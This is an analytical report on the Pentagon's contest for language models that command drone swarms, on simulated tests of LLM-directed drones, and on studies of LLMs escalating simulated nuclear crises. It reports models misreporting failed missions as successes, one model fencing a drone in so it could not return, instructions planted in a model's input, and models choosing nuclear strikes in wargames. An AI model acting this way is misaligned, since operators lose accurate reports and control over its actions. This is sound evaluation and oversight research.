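Several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that even some defence officials were alarmed at the idea of connecting chatbots to weapons. They thought it important to limit generative AI to translating orders and not let it control how drones behave. This distinction works fairly well for one of the Pentagon's examples, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (USVs are uncrewed boats), because the order already specifies the vehicles, the distance and the direction.

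It works much less well for "search the valley but stay clear of the village". A person would understand this easily, but drones need coordinates, heights and times, so whatever translates the sentence has to supply them.

| Words | What the drones need | Two reasonable readings |
|---|---|---|
| "search" | An object and a level of detail | One fast pass for vehicles, or a slow one for people |
| "the valley" | A boundary | The flat floor, or everything up to the ridges |
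| "but" | A priority | The village limit always wins, or it gives way if the search would fail |
| "stay clear of" | A distance | 100 metres, or one kilometre |
| "the village" | An outline | The main cluster of houses, or the outlying farms as well |

With two readings of each part, there are 32 possible missions, and some differ greatly. Suppose the valley is six kilometres long and two wide, with a round village 600 metres across in the middle. The drones start at the southern end, have cameras that point straight down, and may not leave the valley. If they must stay 100 metres from the village, they can search 96 per cent of the valley. If they must stay one kilometre away, the forbidden zone reaches both sides of the valley, so they can't get past it and can search only about 31 per cent, all of it in the south.

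Either margin is a fair translation, but a commander who chose neither and then hears "search complete, nothing found" may believe the northern half is empty.

The order also omits the exceptions. If a drone's battery is failing and its shortest way home crosses the village, it could cross and risk falling on a house, or go round and probably come down in a field. The order doesn't say which it should do, so that has to be decided some other way, such as by a rule written in advance or by the model.

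Translation therefore involves decisions whenever an order is incomplete, as most ordinary orders are, and it matters who makes them. Engineers could make many of them beforehand. For example, they could set a standard margin of 500 metres, so that the model only has to match "stay clear" to that margin. AI Spectrum India, a weak source, reports that the contest requires something similar, with actions selected from "platform playbooks". The approach makes sense. In the simulated drone defence by Ullah and colleagues, a low-cost model did much better when it could choose only from prepared settings.

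The software could also show the operator its interpretation of an order on a map before the drones take off. The operator would easily notice a red circle that blocks the whole valley and could shrink it in a few seconds. This requires the screen that voice control was supposed to make less necessary, but the check seems well worth the time for a new or unusual order.

Even then, the officials' distinction holds only if the language model's work ends when the mission begins. Breaking Defense reports that the orchestrator has to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. Suppose a van drives out of the village into the search area. The orchestrator must then determine whether "stay clear of the village" covers people who have just left it. If conventional software applies a fixed rule about vehicles, the language model has still only translated. If the model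 works out a new answer, it is controlling the drones' behaviour, though a company could describe its role as translation.

### The case for one operator and many vehicles

Most drones currently need one operator each. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that Ukrainian units work this way and that American commanders can't spare the troops to do the same. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025. An army with too few operators would get limited use from buying that many.

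Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes. One person could then manage at most twenty, with no time for anything else. If the operator can give one 30-second order to ten drones, managing the same twenty takes only one minute in every ten.

Speech is also usually faster than typing for people under stress, and it suits soldiers, who would rather watch their surroundings than a screen. According to a Space Force request for voice-controlled supply vehicles, excerpted by G2Xchange, conventional screens often add to an operator's mental burden and make it harder to follow what is happening, particularly where noise and conditions make manual controls impractical. Noise also hampers speech recognition, which Breaking Defense considers less advanced than AI's handling of text.

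Plain language may also make it easier to set limits. A menu contains only the limits its designer thought of, but an officer who knows about a wedding at the eastern farm can say "keep away from the eastern farm until dark". The officer may also be more likely to state such a limit if it takes only a few seconds. A record of the spoken order would later show what the officer wanted, which a list of coordinates often can't.

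Much of this does not need a frontier model. *Team Players*, an article by Strachan in a maritime magazine, describes an Army research system that used statistical classifiers to work out from soldiers' speech what they wanted. Primordial Labs sells a voice interface for drones called Anura and says it has field-tested a voice system with Army special operators. A frontier model would probably handle unusual orders better, but for "hold position" or "return", a small program with a fixed vocabulary may be safer because it can reject a phrase it doesn't recognise instead of guessing.

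### How a fleet can go wrong together

Strachan supports the idea of an orchestrator but warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing can change the meaning. People misunderstand orders too, but when each drone has its own operator, a misunderstanding usually affects only one drone.

Suppose a person and an orchestrator each misread one order in fifty. If twenty operators each control one drone and interpret an order independently, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one drone goes to the wrong place, but almost no chance that all twenty do. If one orchestrator directs all twenty drones, there is a 2 per cent chance that the whole fleet goes to the wrong place. Both arrangements misdirect an average of 0.4 drones per order.

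A shared mistake that sends twenty drones over the village could look like an attack rather than the nuisance of a single stray drone. But an operator may notice sooner when the whole fleet turns the wrong way. A shared mistake is therefore most dangerous when it is hard to see, such as a margin that is slightly too narrow for every drone.

Lost radio links make errors harder to correct. Jamming or hills may cut the drones off, and the guidance calls for designs that allow for this. It also requires a realistic display of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has been silent for three minutes could be anywhere within three kilometres of its last reported position, an area of 28 square kilometres, more than twice the size of the valley. If the screen still shows the drone at its last position, the operator may think that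 an order to stop has reached it.

The drones also need instructions for what to do when the link fails. If they always go home, an enemy can defeat them with a jammer, but if they always continue, the operator can't stop them when something has gone wrong. It is usually acceptable for them to keep searching a valley without a link, but much less so to continue towards an attack, because the human on the loop can no longer veto it.

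An unnamed person reportedly defended Anthropic's proposal by saying that the system would not cross the company's limit on fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor and stop it. That defence would hold only while the link to the drones worked, unless the drones had to break off whenever they lost it.

Another problem is that a person may approve the aim of a mission without seeing any individual action. The commander who orders the search does not choose to have drone 14 circle a farmhouse for ten minutes at 30 metres, which may frighten a family. If the contest's last stage includes attacks, a single approval at the start could cover strikes on objects that nobody had seen when it was given.

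Strachan opens with an imagined underwater mission that handles this better. An officer tells three vehicles to investigate a contact and report. The officer orders a strike, using a personal authorisation code, only after looking at the image. Strachan argues that people must state any delegated authority clearly, limit it and be able to reverse it, and that the software should never infer it. A simple safeguard would be to give permission to attack only through a separate signal that the language model cannot produce.

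That safeguard would also help against deception. Strachan notes that enemies might try to plant instructions in the model's input, which may take less skill than breaking into conventional software. With the safeguard in place, a false message could still send the drones to the wrong valley, but it couldn't authorise an attack.

### A test of whether the operator understands

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest opened, said the human must "always" have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He called the human "the ethical decision maker".

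A lower workload doesn't show that an entry meets this standard. An operator may be relaxed because the drones are working well or because the display doesn't show when they aren't. According to Newsroom America, the evaluation focused on software that lets operators "task, manage and understand" the vehicles, but the Pentagon has not said how it measured understanding.

In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley began testing pilots' awareness by freezing a flight simulator without warning, blanking the displays and asking them what was happening. Evaluators could do the same during a simulated search, asking the operator which drones had lost contact, where the village boundary was and what drone 7 would do next. They would then compare the answers with the computer's records.

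Evaluators should test whether the operator knows why the drones are acting as they are by asking for predictions, such as what the drones will do if a van leaves the village or if half of them lose their link. An operator who can answer correctly understands enough to intervene in time. Repeating the software's explanation is weaker evidence of understanding, because that explanation may be wrong.

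The evaluators should also plant errors. In some runs they could change the margin around the village from one kilometre to 100 metres and count how often the operator notices before launch. In others they could cut the links to six drones, order a recall and ask the operator how many received it. Operators should not know which runs contain errors.

Repeating these tests with five, twenty and fifty vehicles would show how many one person can command. If operators answer almost everything correctly with twenty drones but only half with fifty, fifty is too many for that task, even if the software can fly them all. The limit would probably be higher for a search than for an attack, where each mistake does more harm. No test could prove Donovan's "always", so the Pentagon would also have to decide how many wrong answers it could accept.

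### Who will answer for these systems

The contest may end before the organisation meant to take charge of such drones exists. Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. An internal memo dated 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating that officer and a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

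Until then, a temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. Its leaders are Owen West and Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL who also spoke for the orchestrator programme in November. Both report directly to Hegseth. West took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, one of the contest's organisers, to lead the team. The command needs legislation, although the memo says that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

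Companies that do well in the contest are supposed to receive contracts for large-scale use immediately. Troops could therefore receive an orchestrator months before the new command is ready to take responsibility for it.

Hegseth wants the command to both buy and use drones. The people who choose the software would then have to deal with its failures, which should encourage them to fix problems quickly. But they would also have a reason to play down failures in software they chose. An evaluator outside Project Agincourt and the new command should therefore run the tests with planted errors.

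After a mistake, investigators would need to know where it began. If the fleet flew over the village, for example, the operator may have forgotten to mention it, or the model may have marked the wrong village. The operator could have caught the mistake if the map showed it clearly, but the map may have shown nothing. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a record of the spoken words, the coordinates the model produced, what was on the screen and when each link failed. AI Spectrum India reports that the contest requires detailed logs. Without them, the operator would probably be blamed, because the spoken order is the easiest part to remember.

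## Language models directing groups of drones in simulation

The Pentagon has published no results from its contest to command drone swarms in plain language, so the best public evidence on whether language models can do this comes from civilian research. Most of that research uses simulated drones and peaceful tasks, such as surveying a field or finding a fire. In one 2026 study the language model made decisions throughout the flight, while in another it planned once and ordinary software then flew the drones.

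### Deciding throughout the flight

Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, asked how ready language models are for drone missions where failure has serious consequences. They gave each of six models ten simulated drones and an instruction in plain English. The model then ran the mission from take-off to landing, repeatedly reading the drones' positions and sending new commands. Nobody reviewed its plan or intervened. Each model attempted each of four tasks ten times, making 240 runs in total.

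In two of the tasks, the drones had to survey a rectangle 400 metres by 300 metres, once with a planning tool that worked out where each drone should go and once without it. In a third, they had to form a star with five metres between them. In the last, they had to collect readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to switch on irrigation if the air was too dry or too hot. The table gives the share of successful runs for four of the models.

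| Model | Survey with tool | Survey without tool | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, are smaller models and never completed the irrigation task.

GPT-5.2 scored lower with the planning tool than without it, but the two surveys had different pass criteria, so the difference is not good evidence that the tool is harmful. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. Without it, a run passed if one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and none collided. With the tool, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but then failed to land them or shut them down. Its 100 per cent score without the tool is very weak evidence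 that it can survey a field.

A fixed rule could deal with forgotten landings. The irrigation errors are more worrying, because the decision needed only two averages and two thresholds. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to withhold water the field needed. The field needed water in about half the runs, so random guessing would have worked about as well.

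Even GLM 4.7's perfect survey score is limited evidence of reliability, because a system that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times out of ten in about 6 per cent of such tests. However, all six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Iannoli and colleagues report how long missions took but not the delay before each command. GLM 4.7's successful surveys took about 250 seconds with the tool and 351 without it.

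### Planning once before take-off

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model a narrower job. An operator types a one-sentence request, such as to check the houses because one might be on fire. The model uses the request and an old aerial map to choose up to 15 points to inspect. Fixed software then divides the points among one to five drones and plans their routes. In flight, a small image model on each drone checks a picture every 16 metres and reports any that seem to show the incident, but the routes do not change.

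The team kept the route calculations separate from the language model because, in a prototype where the model wrote that code, one model rescaled the coordinates without any warning, which shifted every route.

The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, or 95.7 per cent. The three language models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max) did about equally well. In five of the 11 failures, the language model marked no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over it but the image model failed to report it.

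A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident, however many false alarms came with it. The system reported 37 pictures in the median mission, and in a typical search for a burning house about a third of the reported pictures showed no fire. By this measure, a program that reported every picture would have succeeded in 250 of 255 missions, more than the real system did. Every map contained an incident, so the study does not show how many false alarms an operator would get when nothing is wrong.

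The measure is still reasonable for a fire brigade, since missing a burning house is much worse than looking at a dozen useless pictures. It would be a poor measure for an armed drone, where a false report could get someone killed.

The overall figure also depends heavily on house fires, which made up 210 of the 255 missions and were all set on the same 30 maps. The system found only 11 of 15 vehicle collisions. Sautenkov and colleagues also chose the image model's questions and alarm thresholds using the maps they tested it on, which probably inflated the result.

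The system shows the operator the marked points before launch, so a person could review the plan. But nobody played the operator in the study, and it is unknown whether people would notice a missing point.

The software's own work, including planning and checking the pictures, took a median of 135 to 180 seconds depending on the language model. For house fires, the flight time in seconds with N drones was roughly

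$$T(N) = 332 + \frac{174}{N}$$

One drone would need about 506 seconds for the search, two about 419 and five about 367. Each drone has to fly to the area and back, and adding drones doesn't shorten that trip. Adding a second drone achieves half of the maximum possible time saving. A large swarm launched from one base may therefore speed up a search much less than its size suggests.

### A separate controller for spacing and boundaries

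In a common safety design, the language model proposes where the drones should go, and a conventional program enforces limits on spacing, speed and airspace. Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues built an early example, *SwarmGPT* (2024), for drone performances set to music. It developed from *Swarm-GPT* (2023), which Jiao, Patel and colleagues had already shown at three live events.

In SwarmGPT, GPT-4 chooses positions or ready-made movements, such as a spiral, to match the beats of a song. A safety filter then looks for smooth paths that reach those positions on time. In simplified form, the paths must satisfy

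$$\|p_i-p_j\| \ge d, \qquad p_{\min} \le p_i \le p_{\max}, \qquad \|v_i\| \le v_{\max}$$

Here p is a drone's position and v is its velocity. The first condition keeps any two drones at least a distance d apart, the second keeps each drone inside the arena, and the third limits its speed. The filter recalculates the paths eight times a second, whereas GPT-4 took about 7.5 seconds to answer.

Iannoli and colleagues tested a system without such a filter. They instructed the models to keep the drones a safe distance apart, and relied on the models to do it. Across ten attempts at the star formation, GPT-5.2's drones had three collisions and GLM 4.7's had two, while Qwen3 8B's had many more. To make the test hard, they sent drones to distant places in the star, so that their paths were likely to cross. A separate controller would probably have prevented most of these collisions.

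The filter cannot make every plan usable, though. Schuck and colleagues counted a plan as a failure if it was garbled or put two drones in the same place at the same time. When GPT-4 wrote coordinates for each drone, only about half of its plans for ten drones were usable, and none of its plans for the largest swarms were. When it chose from 12 ready-made movements and could correct its errors, 85 to 100 per cent of its plans were usable, for swarms of up to 200 drones. These results are further evidence for restricting a model to prepared options.

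For the real performances, the team calculated every path beforehand, partly to make sure the filter would find a solution. Drones that must replan in flight can't have every path calculated in advance, so they need a safe fallback, such as hovering, for when the filter finds no path.

Boundaries are easier to enforce than spacing. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) asked 11 models to send a simulated drone 50 kilometres away, far outside its permitted area. The model declined in 48 of the 110 trials, and in the other 62 a geofence (a boundary enforced by separate software) blocked the command. The geofence also stopped a real drone from leaving its area mid-flight.

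### Safe flight towards the wrong goal

Suppose a walker is lost on the north slope of a mountain, and the model sends eight drones to search the south slope. The controller flies them without error, keeping them apart, above the trees and away from the ski lift, but they don't find the walker because they are searching the wrong slope.

Real examples include the five missions in which Sautenkov and colleagues' system marked no point near the incident, and the wrong irrigation decisions. The drones could fly safely in both cases, so rules about spacing and boundaries would not have caught the mistakes.

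A model can also set the boundaries wrongly, which is another reason to keep such limits out of its control. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated trials, GLM-4.7 Flash flew a drone to a hospital, drew a new boundary around it and switched the boundary on. The software then refused every command that would have brought the drone home.

An operator may not learn about a mistake from the model's report. Of 123 failed trials in Ramos Silva and Burke's study, the models reported 62 as successes. In 30 of those 62, the model repeated a false message from the researchers' own software, so the models were only partly the cause of the false reports, but the operator would have been misled either way. In one trial, the drone should have been at the launch point when the model reported the mission complete, but the position the model gave was 1,209 metres away. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude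 that a guardrail "cannot supply the commander's judgment".

### What human review adds

The best evidence for human review comes from *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They simulated an emergency at a chemical plant with 40 robots, 14 of them aircraft. A language model proposed how to do each task, formal rules fixed the order of tasks, and a person could confirm or change the plans. Without the human check, the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The check added about 13 seconds to planning, which seems well worth it in a rescue.

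The system cut the average number of interventions by 77 per cent compared with manual planning. But in an 11-minute demonstration, a single operator performed 140 actions, about one every five seconds. An operator working at that pace would have little time to think about whether the whole mission made sense.

Chen and colleagues also tested the system with 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists. The abstract reports a 49 per cent fall in physiological stress, but in the results that figure comes from a workload questionnaire, and stress fell by about 11 per cent. Specialists intervened 1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3 for non-specialists, and produced better plans. The researchers attribute the difference to the non-specialists' unfamiliarity with the work. A reviewer who can't recognise a good rescue plan may approve whatever the system proposes.

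*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that, with three simulated drones, its system replanned successfully in 97 per cent of the cases an operator flagged. This figure is encouraging, but it excludes bad plans that the operator failed to flag.

### From the simulator to a contested sky

Tests with real drones have been small and carefully controlled. Schuck and colleagues flew up to 20 drones indoors. Chen and colleagues used two drones and six ground robots in a model plant measuring 16 metres by 14. They needed three operators for the eight robots, and each operator intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. Ramos Silva and Burke's drones succeeded in 25 of 27 trials, but they flew one at a time in netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

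*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes an outdoor flight in which a drone followed an instruction to search three areas within 60 seconds and avoid no-fly zones. The flight was closer to real use, but it involved only one drone and a map with the zones already marked. No language model directed several drones outdoors in any of these trials.

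Outdoors, an enemy could defeat even a good safety controller by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation. SwarmGPT's filter used positions from a motion-capture system, and the drones stayed within about five centimetres of their planned paths. If two drones' reported positions were each wrong by 20 metres, the filter could calculate a safe gap between them just before they collided. A geofence that relied on the same positions could let a drone into a forbidden area.

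In at least one test of a lost link, Ramos Silva and Burke disconnected the controlling program for four minutes during a simulated survey. The drone continued and finished the 37.8-minute flight because its plan was stored on board. However, that run used a fixed script. When language models supervised a long survey, only three of nine trials succeeded.

GPT-6.1 Sol did well in Sautenkov and colleagues' study, where drones searched for synthetic fires and oil spills added to the maps and nobody tried to deceive them. In Ullah and colleagues' simulated drone defence, however, it often ignored intruders disguised as birds. A high score in a search without deception is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform when someone is hiding or laying a false trail.

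The tests also leave out people on the ground. Iannoli and colleagues counted collisions between drones, so a mission that flew low over a crowd could still have counted as a success. A controller can keep drones away from a school marked on its map, but protecting a family camping in a field requires a way to detect them and a rule that covers them.

The volunteers at the chemical plant knew that nobody would die if they made a mistake, but their heart rates still rose when a plan failed and they had to find another way to do the task. In a real attack, operators would also be frightened and perhaps exhausted, and several plans might fail at once.

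## Escalation by language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike the drone tests, studies by other researchers have asked language models to decide whether to start or widen a war, usually in invented crises between nuclear states. The models often threatened to use nuclear weapons and sometimes used them, but how often they did either depended heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the question.

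### Two nuclear powers and thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but a small army, and Beta has 347 warheads and a huge army. On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

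The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder, a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They read only descriptions of the actions, while the simulation used values hidden from them to work out who had gained ground.

| Kind of action | Options | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
| Return to the starting positions | 1 | 0 |
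| Diplomatic and economic pressure, conventional war | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals, a test explosion, a threat to military forces | 4 | 125 to 350 |
| Limited nuclear strikes | 3 | 450 to 725 |
| Threats to destroy cities | 2 | 850 and 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 |

The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

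Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear signal or anything above it, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the action by one to three steps. Only the model that had the accident learned that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival about one, although each was prompted to consider it. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

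### Nuclear threats, limited strikes and all-out war

At least one side reached a value of 450 or more in 95 per cent of the games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. The true rate of nuclear use may be a little lower, because threats to destroy cities have higher values than these limited strikes, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would also count. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of threatening cities.

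The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strikes or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats to cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, but accidents escalated both choices to all-out war.

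In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said that the models use battlefield nuclear weapons "routinely". This fairly describes the games but not the individual choices. The 21 games contained about 650 choices. The paper counts 28 at 450 or above, excluding those made on the last turn of a game. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70. Between 4 and 11 per cent of choices were therefore at that level.

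A low rate per move can still produce a high rate per game. If each move independently had a probability *q* of reaching 450, the chance of at least one such move in an average game of 31 moves would be

$$P = 1-(1-q)^{31}$$

This gives 80 per cent when *q* is 0.05 and 96 per cent when it is 0.10. The rate per game matters more for judging danger, because a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

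In the only game that stayed below 450, GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signals.

### Why losing models never made concessions

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, although losing models sometimes reduced their violence and models returned to their starting positions 45 times.

Nuclear escalation rarely made the other side back down. After any nuclear action, including a signal, the rival chose something less forceful on the next turn 25 per cent of the time. After an action at 450 or above, it did so 18 per cent of the time by one count in the paper and 14 per cent by another. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a popular account of the study, applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical strikes, which makes them look more effective than they were.

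The game's rules help to explain the lack of concessions. A concession lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much, and deaths did not lower a player's score. The prompts also discouraged concessions, and one included a warning that backing down would make allies defect. A real leader might give up a disputed province to save a city, but a player who did so in this game would score worse. The result is therefore good evidence that the models pursued the goal they were given, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse to compromise in a real crisis.

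*AI goes nuclear* (2026), a news article, reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation also questioned whether the design encouraged escalation. The deadlines may also have encouraged it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in all of those with deadlines. But some of the prompts with deadlines did more than limit the time. In one, the model was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

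The scenario about a race for mineral deposits provides cleaner evidence, because its text does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It used a tactical nuclear weapon, on the reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

Models respond very differently to the same incentives, so the incentives only partly explain escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in which launching a nuclear weapon always won and the enemy could not retaliate. With English prompts, Mistral Large 3 launched every time. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing badly, but never when its side was level or ahead.

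Launch rates also varied with language. With the sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. If American and Japanese officers consulted the same model during a crisis, they might get different advice about the same facts. This is speculative, though, since Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

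### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads the Thunderforge planning project, created the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026. It does not give models a score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts, of which 76 are about escalation and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

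In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state by choosing one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option was lowest for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, at 8 per cent, and highest for GLM-4.7, at 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

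It is hard to say whether 8 or 23 per cent is high, because the researchers collected no answers from human experts for comparison. A model answering at random would choose a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time, since two of the five options are nuclear.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results varied enormously.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 was trying to do | How often it reached nuclear use |
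|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Gain territory before time ran out | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Win a game in which launching always won | 93–100% of decisions |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state, with no score | Under 2% of answers |

The rows do not measure the same thing, since a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game but only one in the benchmark. But Touchent's test and the benchmark both count single decisions, and the gap between them is still very large. This gap strongly supports the objection that games reward boldness. It also means that one test cannot show whether a model is cautious in general.

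Even within the benchmark, a model's restraint on one subject did not extend to others. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model. In the arms-control scenarios, it declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time.

### Different answers to the same question

Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The share ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

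The figure of 43 per cent makes the models seem less consistent than they were. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would repeat it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also left the models' temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, at 1, so some variation was expected. They also shuffled the options before each run, although the models showed little preference for any position.

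The disagreement still matters for anyone using a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues found that 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked once and received a nuclear threat could easily have received a milder answer by asking again.

Consistency would not make the advice good, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

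Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues had reported a similar problem in 2024, in simulated military crises where models answered in their own words. The models' decisions changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, and also when they reran it unchanged, so the inconsistency is not just a product of multiple-choice questions.

### The acting country and the wording

The benchmark's scenarios don't refer to current alliances, so the researchers could put different countries in the same situation. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. North Korea had the highest rate for every model except Claude, which chose nuclear options more often for France and Pakistan.

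This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines or a bias in the model, and the benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model might reasonably take its doctrine into account. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the scenarios are the same for every country, so the model may also be repeating a stereotype.

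The pattern may not be stable either. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. That benchmark covered foreign policy more broadly and used older models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

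Adding alarming sentences had a smaller effect than changing the country. The researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another mentioning a possible nuclear strike on strategic targets. These raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly. The two sentences always appeared together, so their separate effects are unknown.

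GPT-5.2's behaviour changed far more under Payne's deadlines than it did here, possibly because a deadline in a game makes defeat certain, while a sentence about survival only makes the situation sound serious.

### When "none of the above" was an option

A fixed list of options may force a model to recommend something it would not otherwise suggest. To test this, the researchers took a random tenth of the scenarios and reran one prompt from each, adding a "None of the above" option with space to suggest something else. The models chose that option in 12 of 64 answers on escalation (19 per cent) and 28 of 72 on the other subjects (39 per cent). All 14 of the arms control answers that chose it proposed conditional cooperation.

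The two experts who wrote the scenarios then compared the 40 suggestions with the original options. For 28 suggestions, at least one expert found a match with the answer that the same model had usually given in the main test. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer, and four were more forceful. The fixed list therefore does not explain most of the escalation results, but it seems to make models look somewhat less cooperative on arms control. The check was small, with only eight escalation prompts.

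### What the earlier wargames found

Much of this work follows *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In the study's wargame, eight simulated nations, all run by the same language model, chose from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models tested escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers.

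Newer studies confirm that models can escalate and that different models behave differently, but they find clearer patterns than Rivera and colleagues did in 2024. Escalation seemed sudden and hard to predict in that earlier work, whereas Payne linked GPT-5.2's escalation to deadlines. He suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. He cannot prove it because OpenAI does not publish the training details.

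In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame that had no nuclear options and simulated a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Every later study described here has also shown this sensitivity to the scenario. Payne's simulation and the benchmark did not compare models with people, so it is unclear whether current models are still more aggressive than experts.

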